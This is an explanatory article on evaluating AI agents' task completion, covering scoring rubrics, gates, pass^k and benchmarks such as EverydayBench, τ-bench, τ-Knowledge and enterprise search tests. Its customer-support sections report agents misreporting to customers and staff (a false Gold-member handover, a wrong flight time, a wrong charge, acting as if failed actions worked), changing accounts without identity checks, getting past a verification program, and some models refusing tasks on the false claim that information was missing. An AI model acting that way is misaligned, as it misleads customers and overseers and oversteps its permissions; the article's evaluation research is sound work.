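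The user asked for the files, so the criterion is legitimate. But to pass, the response had to include five records: the group chat, the calendar entry for travel, the receipts showing the group's usual spending, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. Calling all five "decisive" is the task author's interpretation. Another criterion in the same rubric forbids a restaurant that conflicts with a guest's shellfish allergy. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a note that omits the voucher file gets the same result as one that recommends a restaurant where that guest could have a serious allergic reaction.

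Grading errors also accumulate across criteria. Human annotators who checked a sample of the ShellBench judge's verdicts confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an output meets, again independently, a perfect output would fail a nine-criterion rubric 17% of the time.

Partial credit loses less information than all-or-nothing scoring. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) tested agents on 200 long web-browsing tasks with an average of 6.1 criteria each. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 44.5% of tasks. The two measures can also rank models differently. Qwen-3.5-4B met slightly more of the criteria on average than the larger Qwen-3.5-9B (42.9% against 42.6%), but fully completed fewer tasks (10.7% against 13.5%).

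Grading the criteria one at a time helps, whichever score an evaluator reports. Jang and colleagues compared two kinds of automatic pass-or-fail verdict with human ratings of 120 runs. Chance-corrected agreement with the human ratings (κ) was 0.849 when a judge checked each criterion separately and a run passed only if it met them all, and 0.508 when a judge gave one overall verdict. The human annotators also rated each criterion separately, which may have favoured the first method.

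EverydayBench uses a compromise. If wᵢ is the weight of component i, with the weights summing to 1, and sᵢ is its score from 1 to 5, the overall score is:

score = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / 5

A task passes if its total score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. Suppose a task has four equally weighted components, and three score 5. If the fourth scores 2, the total is 17 out of 20, or 85%, but the task fails because that component is below 3. If the fourth scores 3, the total is 90% and the task passes.

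Whether this rule would catch Plan A depends on how the author groups the criteria. If wheelchair access is a separate component, the plan scores 1 on it because of the stairs and fails. If access is part of a general hotel component, a well-priced room in a good location might score 3 despite the stairs, and the plan could pass. An explicit gate for wheelchair access would fail the plan under either grouping.

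Gates are most useful for catching harm and broken prohibitions, which a correct result can conceal. Of the 40,871 ShellBench attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11.2%) failed at least one safety criterion, such as keeping private details out of a message. But making every criterion a gate produces an all-or-nothing rubric, so gates are best reserved for failures that would make the user reject the whole result. Reporting the share of outputs that met every criterion is also useful, because that share does not depend on the weights.

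### What EverydayBench found

Huang and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools), sometimes at different levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest pass rate; each passed 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). The pass rate over all 1,771 runs was 32.30%.

These rates depend on the pass mark. Among the 19 configurations in the main comparison, 31.72% of runs pass at the mark of 85%, while 53.86% would pass at 75% and 7.38% at 95%. The minimum component score matters much less, since removing it would let only five more runs pass. The ranking of the configurations barely changes for pass marks between 75% and 90%. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which agents complete more tasks than of what share of everyday tasks they can complete.

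To validate the judge's grading, two annotators graded samples of the same items. On 90 pairs of a claim and its cited page, agreement (κ) averaged 0.709 between the judge and the annotators, and was 0.810 between the two annotators. On 72 rubric components, the figures were 0.628 and 0.642, so the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Even with written anchors, though, the two annotators often gave different scores.

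The researchers also planted 472 faults in agents' outputs, for example by altering a price, changing a name or swapping one citation for another. The full method flagged 428 of them, or 90.7%. A judge that had the rubric but no results from the programs and source checks flagged 83.1%, and a judge with only a general instruction flagged 80.7%. The gap was widest for altered values, where the full method flagged 103 of 120, the judge with the rubric flagged 81 and the judge with the general instruction flagged 89.

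The full method also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims, a false-alarm rate of 11.7%. The paper doesn't report this rate for the two simpler judges, so they may have missed some faults because they flag fewer claims overall. All the planted faults were in how sources supported the claims, so the test shows that separate source checks are useful, but not that the rubrics catch an answer that neglects a user's need or proposes an unworkable plan.

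Grading against live pages has a drawback too, because changes to the web can change the scores. When the researchers regraded the same outputs after 30 days, such changes had lowered the average score from 68.98% to 61.42%. An evaluator who wants to compare systems should grade all their outputs promptly or save the pages.

Huang and colleagues then examined why components scored below 5 in four high-scoring configurations and six low-cost ones. They sorted the reasons into three categories: intent (needs the user did not state), research (finding and supporting the information), and delivery (putting it into the final files). A model did most of the sorting and agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 cases. The table gives the number of components that lost marks, with the rate per 100 components in brackets.

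| Where the output lost marks | High-scoring configurations | Low-cost configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 218 (16.5) | 441 (22.3) |
| Research | 389 (29.5) | 643 (32.5) |
| Delivery | 149 (11.3) | 424 (21.4) |
| Total | 756 (57.3) | 1,508 (76.2) |

Most of the high-scoring group's losses were small, and 72% of the components where it lost marks scored 4. The group's most common research fault was making a claim that went beyond its source. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed that a bookshop reward customers for referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the thank-you. The low-cost group lost 8.2 marks per 100 components for output that was missing or in the wrong format, compared with 1.1 for the high-scoring group.

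In just over half of the high-scoring group's intent failures, the agent had looked into the point but did not report it properly. One user wanted official wage figures for software developers as a proxy for machine learning engineers' wages. GPT-6.1 Sol found that the official category also includes software testers, but left this out of the table and summary it delivered.

In the other intent failures, the agent never looked into the user's need. One user planned to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to short-term guests, and asked for a quick check of the market. The city restricts short-term rentals of whole homes whose owners live elsewhere, so a new buyer might never earn the revenue the market figures suggest. GPT-6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, noted only that the property had to be legally eligible and did not check the local rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 also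 gave a general reminder about the rules, added that it had not verified them, and scored 1 on that component. An answer could support every market figure with a source and still encourage the user to buy a cabin she could not legally rent out.

### How far to credit needs the user never stated

The cabin buyer didn't ask about the law, but it is fair to expect the answer to check it, because the purchase makes no sense without permission to rent out the cabin. Other unstated needs are less clear. In another EverydayBench task, the user asked for a recommendation among three gifts based on price, rating, number of reviews and relevance. The anchor for a score of 5 also required a disadvantage of the chosen gift compared with a specific runner-up. Claude Opus 5.5 lost a point for not giving one, although the user had not asked for it.

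A rubric's author may treat personal preferences as the user's needs. Huang and colleagues exclude "unexpressed preferences" from their definition of completion but include what a user would reasonably expect, and people can disagree about which of the two a given criterion reflects.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) offer three tests for requirements that the user never states. For their benchmark of 205 scenarios, two independent experts checked that an agent could discover each requirement without tricks, that people in general would share the expectation, and that each criterion had an objective pass condition. In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so that they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone's settings send different sound to each ear and favour one side, so the agent should switch to mono sound and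 centre the balance. The final settings show whether it did.

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models tested, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. The authors kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and another passed, so these rates do not show how often agents miss unstated needs in ordinary requests. They acknowledge that the requirements reflect their own perspective and may not suit users of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds.

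Of the three tests, discoverability does the most to keep a criterion fair. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made parts of the instructions for 48 tasks ambiguous or removed them, but still graded agents against the full instructions. When the unclear part was a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain files, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance with the constraints fell by 73. This result is a good reason to state constraints, but it is harder to interpret as a measure of the agents, because an agent that cannot find out about a rule can only obey it by luck.

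An evaluator who is unsure how much weight to give unstated needs can score them separately. In *AURA* (2026), a model judge gives each response one score for the literal question and another for the need behind it. Readers who disagree about the unstated needs can still agree on the first score.

A reasonable policy is to match the penalty to the consequence. If neglecting a discoverable need would defeat the user's goal, as with the rental rules or the hotel stairs, the criterion should be a gate. If neglecting it would only make the result less useful, the criterion should carry a few points. If independent reviewers cannot agree that users would expect the response to address the need, the author should leave the criterion out.

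### When leaving the task undone is the right outcome

AM-Bench counts a run that waits for a needed clarification as incomplete, although it recognises that waiting can be appropriate. An evaluator can avoid scoring such runs as failures by putting justified non-completion in a separate category, provided that category has its own criteria.

When an agent should refuse a request, the success criteria should cover what it must deliver instead. In one CL-bench task, a user wanted a drone to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind, and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. The model's instructions were to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused the command, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and never specified the drone or the destination. The user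 still had no workable way to make the delivery, and the response met two of the four criteria.

The criteria should also state when failing to complete the task is not justified. Some models tested on CL-bench declined to answer on the grounds that information was missing. Dou and colleagues had supplied everything each task required, so they attributed these refusals to poor comprehension.

On the live web, the evaluator may not know in advance whether a task is possible, but other runs can provide evidence. One EverydayBench task asked for a digest of the past week's work on robots and other embodied AI, drawn from at least three types of source. Qwen3.7-Plus stopped after a few attempts, delivered eight research papers and reported that it had fallen short. GPT-6 Sol found eight items from four types of source for the same request, so Qwen3.7-Plus was not justified in stopping, although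 it was honest about the shortfall.

For the Lisbon trip, an answer that £900 is too little would count as justified non-completion if it gives the cheapest trip that meets every criterion except the budget, states its price, and a search finds no cheaper one. If the grader or another agent finds a suitable trip for £870, the answer is a failure. If nobody finds one within the budget, the answer is more likely to be justified, but this still isn't certain because everyone may have missed the same cheap flight.

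## Customer support: when a case is resolved

Task completion is easier to judge in customer support than on the open web, because an evaluator can compare the company's record of what happened to the account with what its policy required.

Some companies count a case as resolved when the customer stops writing. A stricter definition requires the agent to make the right change in the records and no others, follow policy throughout, and tell the customer accurately what it did. The agent must refuse a change that policy forbids, and hand the case over when policy reserves the change for staff.

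### A rubric for the double charge

Suppose the customer the shop charged twice paid $84 each time. The shop's policy, also invented, has four rules. The agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing anything. It may refund a duplicate payment only after both payments have settled, because a pending payment usually lapses on its own. It must return the money to the original card. Any refund above $200 needs a member of staff.

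The rubric below relies partly on a state check, a program that compares the final records with the required ones.

| | Success criterion | Checked by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment record shows one refund of $84 to the original card | State check | Gate |
| 2 | Nothing else has changed: the order stands, and there is no second refund, voucher or credit | State check | Gate |
| 3 | The agent confirmed the customer's identity before issuing the refund | Log of the agent's actions | Gate |
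| 4 | The reply says that the shop has refunded $84 | Comparison with the payment record | 50 |
| 5 | The reply gives the waiting time on the help page, five to ten working days | Source check | 30 |
| 6 | The reply answers anything else the customer asked | Judgement | 20 |

The agent passes if it clears the gates and earns at least 70 points. An agent that only explains the refund policy fails the first gate, even if the explanation is accurate. One that makes the refund but falsely promises the money within a day passes with 70 points, because the customer will get her money and the groundedness score records the false promise. One that refunds $84 but tells her it refunded $48 earns only 50 points and fails, because she will probably think the shop still owes her money.

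The same complaint can call for a different outcome, so the evaluator should test it against several sets of records.

| What the records show | Right outcome |
|---|---|
| Two settled payments of $84 for one order | Refund $84 |
| One settled payment and one pending | No refund; explain that the pending payment should lapse |
| Two payments for two separate orders | No refund; explain, and offer to cancel the second order |
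| A duplicate payment that the shop refunded yesterday | No second refund; give the date and amount of the first |
| Two settled payments of $640 for one order | Hand the case to a member of staff |

The agent should move money only in the first case. In the other four, an agent that did nothing would leave the payment records correct, so the agent must also pass a check on its explanation or handover. The evaluation should also compare the handover summary with the records, because staff may act on the summary without checking it themselves.

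### How τ-bench tests an agent

The best-known public test of support agents is τ-bench, released in June 2024, which began with an online shop and an airline. A second version, τ²-bench, added a telephone company whose customers must carry out some steps themselves. The latest version, *τ³-Bench* (2026), is from Sierra, a company that builds support agents, and adds a bank and spoken conversations.

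1. A language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent cannot see, state who the customer is, what they want and how they should react to particular offers or refusals.
2. The agent receives the company's policy. The airline, for example, does not let customers change the flights on a basic economy ticket.
3. The agent also receives tools for reading and changing a database of customers, orders or bookings.
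4. The two models exchange messages, and the agent uses its tools, until the simulated customer ends the conversation or the agent hands the case over.
5. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks have further checks, such as whether the agent's messages contain a required figure. The run passes only if every check succeeds.

The program checks the database, so the agent can reach the target state by any route but gets no credit for falsely claiming to have finished. Comparing the whole database also catches extra changes, such as a refund on the wrong order. But the comparison does not cover how the agent reached the final state, or most of what it told the customer.

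*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a larger test of the same kind. Its 507 tasks cover retail, hotel and travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each task has its own checks for wrong, missing and extra effects. When a customer wants a refund for part of an order, for instance, the checks cover the state of the order, the refund, and whether the agent altered another item or any other customer's record. Only 30 tasks also include a check of the agent's final message, so in the other 477 an agent could make the right change, misinform the customer and still pass.

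Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models by their main visible fault. On average, in 79.9% of these runs the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In 10.3% it changed the records incorrectly, in 7.0% it left the customer with an incomplete or contradictory answer, and in 2.9% it looked everything up but never made the change.

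### Measuring reliability with pass^k

An agent that resolves a case once may fail when the next customer brings the same problem, because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. Another common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but a support customer usually gets only one attempt.

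If an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator is the number of possible groups of k runs, and the numerator is the number of those groups that contain no failure. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75, and pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. A simpler method raises 0.75 to the fourth power, which gives 0.32. That method overestimates on average, because a lucky sample raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

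The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks, so it depends on how failures are spread across them. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest has a pass^1 and a pass^4 of 0.5. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has the same pass^1, but a pass^4 of only about 0.06. The first agent is much easier to deploy, because the company can have staff handle the tasks it fails.

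When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Newer models do better, but they still succeed less consistently over repeated attempts than their single-attempt scores suggest. On Thinkingbox, where each model attempted every task 20 times, Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^1, at 66.50%, and a pass^20 of 47.53%. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass^1 of 51.70%. It succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but all 20 times on 10.93%, so most of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes do.

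### τ-Knowledge: the right documents and still the wrong outcome

In the original τ-bench, the agent's policy is short enough to include in its instructions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must first find the rules in a fictional bank's documents. There are 698 documents, totalling about 195,000 tokens. They describe products, internal procedures and 51 tools, which the agent can use only after finding them in the documents. The 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.52 tool calls each.

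In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The bank's procedure requires the agent to check for disputes and replacement cards, have the customer pay off a $75 balance, check whether the bank has already made her offers to stay, and record her reason for leaving. Because she has held the card for three years, the agent should then offer to waive the fee for a year. The simulated customer will accept this offer but has instructions not to ask for it, so an agent that just closes the card as she requested fails.

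Shi and colleagues compared several ways for the agent to search the documents with simply giving it every document the task required. The table gives pass^1 for the five models they ran at high reasoning effort. In the first column of results, the agent used a command line to search the documents as files.

| Model | Agent searches the files | Agent receives every needed document |
|---|---|---|
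| GPT-5.2 | 25.52% | 32.73% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 24.74% | 39.69% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 22.42% | 33.76% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 20.62% | 36.34% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 15.72% | 33.25% |

When models had to search for the documents, the highest completion rate was GPT-5.2's 25.52%, and the highest pass^4 was 13.40%. Supplying the documents helped every model, but even Claude-4.5-Opus then completed only 39.69% of tasks, with a pass^4 of 26.80%. Perfect search would therefore have prevented only a minority of its failures. The rest came from which of the documents' rules it applied, in what order, and what changes it made to the accounts.

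The study shows that access to the right sources is a poor predictor of whether the agent will resolve the case. It did not score groundedness, so it does not show how many failed conversations contained only supported statements. Faults in the test probably explain few of the failures. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one, and annotators found that the simulated customer made a serious error in only 4 of 194 conversations.

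The researchers then had language models explain the failed runs and group the explanations. The four groups they describe account for a little under half of the failures:

- *Poor searches and unwarranted assumptions (about 23%).* A customer asks which account pays the highest bonus for referring a friend, and the agent considers only credit cards.
- *Products that affect one another (about 14.5%).* A customer wants the savings account with the best interest rate. The agent recommends one that pays extra to holders of a particular credit card, although another account pays more without the card.
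- *Actions in the wrong order (about 5%).* A customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the dispute must be resolved before the agent submits the request. Many agents ignored this and took the requests in the order the customer gave them.
- *Trusting the customer over the records (about 4%).* The bank is still reviewing a dispute, but the customer says that it has approved all her disputes and wants the money. Many agents paid without checking.

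In the dispute case, an agent could accurately quote the rules on disputes and credit limits and still cause the customer to lose her credit limit increase. An evaluator who checks each sentence against its source will miss this failure, because it lies in how the two requests affect each other.

Order matters even more in another task. A customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank will not open a business account for anyone with a closed account on record. He also needs an account at least 14 days old to open the new savings account, and closing the current account would leave him with only a 12-day-old one. The agent has to explain the problem, persuade him to change the order and then carry out all four requests.

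A task on this benchmark counts as completed only if every change to the records is right, and the median task needs eight changes. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, gave agents extra written guidance on procedures. The details of individual changes became more accurate in all ten combinations of model and search method, but the share of completed tasks did not rise overall.

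Newer models have roughly doubled the best score, but about half of the cases still end with the wrong outcome. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard for the same bank, listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5% as the top three. The gap between first and third is less than one of the 97 tasks, so the order means little.

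### Corrupt success

An agent can leave the database in the correct state and still behave improperly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs of three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, and counted a success only if it also met six conditions. The agent had to comply with policy and describe it accurately. Its claims about what it had done had to match its actions, and the data it reported had to match the records. It also had to follow the customer's instructions and answer their questions.

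Cao and colleagues call a success that fails any of these conditions a corrupt success. The term usually means that the agent reached the right final state by breaking a required procedure, but their definition also includes false statements to the customer. Two of the six conditions, accurate policy statements and accurate data, in effect test groundedness. The last column below is calculated from the success rates in the other two.

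| Model and domain | Correct final state | Correct state and all six conditions met | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

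The extra conditions reverse the ranking of Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks. They also reduce GPT-5's retail pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.24, and no model scored higher than 0.24 in either domain under these conditions.

In one of the serious cases, a customer complained about a delayed flight and claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as a Gold member when it passed the case to staff. The run received full marks because GPT-5 had looked her up and left the database unchanged. Staff who trusted that description could have given her compensation she was not entitled to.

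In another case, Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to the correct flight but told him it left at 5 pm instead of the recorded 11 pm. The state check correctly passed the booking, but the customer would have arrived at the airport six hours early. Mistral-Large-3 passed a task in which the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209.

GPT-5 judged whether each run, including its own, met the conditions. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes it flagged in the airline domain and confirmed 124. They did not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed, so the true rates could be higher.

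### Which violations matter to the customer

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each run against them. Under this stricter list of rules, 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score on τ²-bench contained at least one violation.

Most violations in that model's runs were trivial. Of the 723 that AgentPex found across all 140 runs, successful or not, 449 were messages in which the agent wrote to the customer and used a tool at the same time. The instructions forbid this, but it doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. In one perfect run, the agent cancelled the two bookings the customer wanted cancelled. AgentPex marked the agent down partly for telling her that her itinerary "now makes more sense", a remark that few customers would object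 to but that broke a rule against subjective comments.

Other violations were dangerous. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity, which would let a stranger take over an account. If the caller was genuine, a state check would miss the violation because the final database would be correct.

Skipping the calculator falls between these extremes. The τ²-bench instructions require agents to use a calculator tool, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added prices itself. In Sharma and colleagues' example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, so the customer lost nothing. But in one of the corrupt successes Cao and colleagues examined, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer the total was $282 when the records implied $542.

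These cases suggest that the penalty for breaking a rule should depend on what the rule protects. If it protects something the evaluator can check directly, such as a total, the evaluator can check that and treat the skipped step as a warning. If it guards against a danger that the test may not contain, such as an impostor, breaking it should fail the run even when no harm followed. The evaluator should count violations of message-format rules separately. The double-charge rubric therefore fails any run that skips the identity check and has no criterion for how the agent added up the payments.

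A stricter standard may be justified because a company may need a complete record of each step for its auditors, and a customer cannot judge which rules exist for that purpose. But a single count of violations is hard to act on. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who receive an alert for every stylistic slip will start to ignore the serious alerts, and they propose separating mandatory rules from advice. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions treat every violation as equally disqualifying and suggest weighting violations by risk.

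For the most serious rules, preventing violations works better than scoring them. One agent that Lim and colleagues tested on the τ-Knowledge bank had a program meant to verify the customer before allowing changes, but the agent could get past it when the program misidentified the stage of the conversation. When the researchers moved the check into the tools that change the records, unauthorised changes fell to 0 of 467 and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

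### Faults in the tasks and the scoring

The target database can be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 runs of Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 11 runs. The benchmark had marked eight successes as failures and three failures as successes, so the official pass rate was about 4.5 percentage points too low.

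In one of the wrongly failed runs, a customer wanted to cancel two bookings and know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and told her the total was $708, the sum of the two remaining bookings. The program failed the run because the agent's reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the bookings she was cancelling.

In one of the wrongly passed runs, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a member of staff without trying to make the return. The agent passed because the target database was the same as the initial one and no other criterion required the return. An evaluator can look for this fault by running an agent that reads records and apologises but never changes anything, then adding criteria to any task it wrongly passes. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the bank's documents. The agents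 then passed only about 2% of tasks, and two of the 97 tasks check that an agent does not invent an answer when it has no information.

The opposite fault is to fail an agent for being helpful. In a case that Cao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket for a simulated customer with a family emergency, then offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but her message also included the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent had no chance to book. The run passed, but if the agent had made the booking, the database would have differed from the target and the run would have failed.

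The developers have corrected some tasks, and Sierra included fixes from outside contributors in τ³-Bench. When Yano, Hirako and colleagues (*J-tau*, 2026) produced a Japanese version in October 2026, they still found that about 10% of the retail and airline tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions did not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could match the target only by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95.1% of the 41 English airline tasks that needed no repair and 27.8% of the six that did.

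They also found that the software averages results incorrectly. It treats an empty reply or a badly formed tool call as a technical fault, retries up to three times and then leaves the run out of the score. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave empty replies in 75 of its 150 airline runs and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the scores of most of the stronger models.

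These faults matter more as scores rise. With the scoring corrected, Qwen3.5-397B completed 98.5% of the telephone company's tasks and 88.9% of the retail ones, in English. When one retail task in ten may be invalid, a difference of a few points between two strong models could come from lucky guesses on invalid tasks. The scores also come from typed conversations. *τ-Voice* (2026), which tested agents on 278 support tasks by voice, found that they kept 30% to 45% of their text performance when the calls included background noise and a range of accents.

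## Internal search: when a question at work has been answered

When an employee searches her company's documents, usually no records change, so a state check has nothing to detect. The evaluator has to judge whether she can now do what she was trying to do, which depends on why she searched.

Sometimes an employee wants a particular document, such as last year's contract with a supplier. The search succeeds if it returns the right version of that document and she has permission to open it. At other times she wants to settle a question, such as whether her leave carries over. She then needs an answer that applies to her, because a list of ten relevant pages would leave her to do most of the work of finding it. She may also need to decide what to do next, such as whether to renew the contract. For that she needs the relevant facts, including those that count against the obvious choice.

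Existing tests cover all three purposes. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) has 41 question templates: 12 about content such as product feedback, 14 about people, 8 about finding documents and other files, and 7 about customers. Experts worded them so that only one form of answer fits. For example, "Which customer has the highest number of unresolved bugs?" could be answered with a company name, an ID number or a contact person, so the template asks for the company's name. This makes grading easier, but employees ask the vague version, and a good assistant has to work out what they need.

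*DRBench* (2025) contains 100 research tasks about decisions, each of which describes the company and the user's role. The answer key lists relevant findings from private documents and the public web, as well as distracting findings from the private documents, so a grader can tell whether a report selected the relevant ones.

### A rubric for the leave question

Suppose the employee who asked about leave after parental leave has a permanent contract in the Dublin office, and the company has a handbook for each country. The Irish handbook, revised in January, lets permanent staff carry over five days of leave until the end of March. Anyone returning from parental leave also keeps all the days they could not take, provided they enter them in the leave system within 30 days of their return.

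| | Success criterion | Checked by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer applies the rule for Ireland and for permanent staff | Reference answer | Gate |
| 2 | The rule is the one in force on the day she asks | Reference answer | Gate |
| 3 | The answer says that she keeps all the days she could not take because of parental leave | Reference answer | Gate |
| 4 | It tells her to enter those days in the leave system, and by when | Reference answer | 50 |
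| 5 | It links to the paragraph that gives the rule, in a document she can open | Source check, using her permissions | 30 |
| 6 | It says that the five-day limit still applies to her other unused days | Reference answer | 20 |
| 7 | It reveals nothing from documents closed to her | Log of retrieved documents | Gate |

An answer passes if it clears the gates and earns at least 70 points. An answer that omits the next step fails, because she could miss the deadline and lose the leave, but one that gives the right rule and links to the wrong page passes with 70 points. The groundedness score records the bad citation.

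An employee cannot check an answer if she does not have permission to open its source. If the assistant quotes a document she has no right to see, it has leaked information, even if the quotation fully answers her question.

A single test question cannot show whether the assistant used the employee's circumstances or happened to find the right page. The evaluator should ask the same question with one fact changed at a time: a colleague in Madrid, a fixed-term contract, a date before the January revision, or no parental leave. If the right answer changes but the assistant's doesn't, the assistant is ignoring that fact.

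### Correct answers that are incomplete

Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) tested search on a more realistic scale in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*. They generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional AI company, including chat messages, emails, support tickets and meeting transcripts. They misfiled some and added near-duplicates with altered facts. For each of 500 questions, a model judge checks whether the answer as a whole agrees with the reference, and separately checks each fact in the reference.

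The public leaderboard combines correctness and completeness into one score, and an incorrect answer gets zero. An answer that gives three of five needed facts without error scores 60%, but one that gives all five and contradicts the reference on a figure scores zero.

The researchers compared three ways of finding documents, with GPT-5.4 writing the answers each time.

| Search method | Correct answers | Needed facts stated |
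|---|---|---|
| Matching keywords | 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Matching meaning | 51.4% | 42.9% |
| An agent exploring the files | 60.6% | 61.1% |

Keyword search produced the most correct answers, but the agent's answers were more complete. An evaluator who reported only correctness would choose keyword search, which could be wrong for employees who need every relevant fact. On the 20 questions that required finding every relevant document, no method gave a correct answer more than 40% of the time. The agent could take up to ten minutes per question, while the other two methods took seconds.

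### Documents that conflict or are out of date

Company documents often disagree because someone corrects a figure in an email but leaves the old one on the wiki. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ. The workplace examples below are invented.

| How the sources relate | Expected response | Example |
|---|---|---|
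| They agree | A direct answer without hedging | Two pages give the same leave limit |
| They differ but are compatible | An answer that combines them | Each office has its own limit |
| They express conflicting opinions or findings | A neutral account of the disagreement | Two teams disagree about why customers leave |
| One is out of date | The current answer, perhaps mentioning the old one | Last year's handbook is still online |
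| One is wrong | The right answer only | A chat message misquotes the limit |

Cattan and colleagues tested models on 458 web queries. With an ordinary prompt, the sources supported between 90.5% and 98.5% of the sentences in the responses, but only 59.4% to 68.3% of the responses handled conflict between sources as expected. One question asked how many people had visited the International Space Station. A poor response presented a count of 258 from May 2022 alongside another source's "over 260", as if the sources disagreed. A good one gave 279 as of March 2024 and described the lower counts as older. Both responses cited their sources, so a groundedness score would not distinguish between them.

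Conflicting opinions were the hardest category. Gemini 2.5 Flash, even with its reasoning mode on, handled only 36.2% of them as expected and often presented only one side. When the researchers told the models which kind of conflict they faced, the share of suitable responses rose by an average of 24 percentage points. The models could usually write the right kind of answer but often did not recognise which kind the question needed.

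Those models are now old, but a test from October 2026 shows that conflicts between sources still cause errors. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 workplace projects in which staff share results, find mistakes and correct them. Every earlier version stays in the collection, which holds 7,140 messages, pages, slides and images. GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest-scoring of the ten models tested, answered 68.0% of the 1,613 questions correctly when given the 50 records that best matched each question. It answered only 55.2% of the questions about conflicts between sources correctly, and 56.1% of those about changes over time.

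Preferring the newest document would not solve the problem. In one project, a team moved a deadline from 1 September at 8 pm to 2 September at 6 pm. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the previous deadline, it gave the new one again. Someone settling a dispute about late work may need the old deadline.

Before testing, the evaluator should write down which documents take precedence and for what dates. If the company has not decided which of two rules applies, the best answer gives both rules and the name of the person who can decide. If the only relevant document has expired, the answer should give the old rule, its date, and a warning that it may no longer apply.

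### When "the sources do not say" completes the task

A statement that the sources lack the answer may be the right outcome or a failure, depending on where the answer is.

| Where the answer is | Does "the sources do not say" complete the task? |
|---|---|
| In no document | Yes, if the reply also names someone who can decide |
| In a document that the search missed | No; the search failed |
| In a retrieved document that the model overlooked | No; the model failed |
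| Only in a document closed to the employee | Yes, if the reply directs her to someone who can help and reveals nothing from the document |

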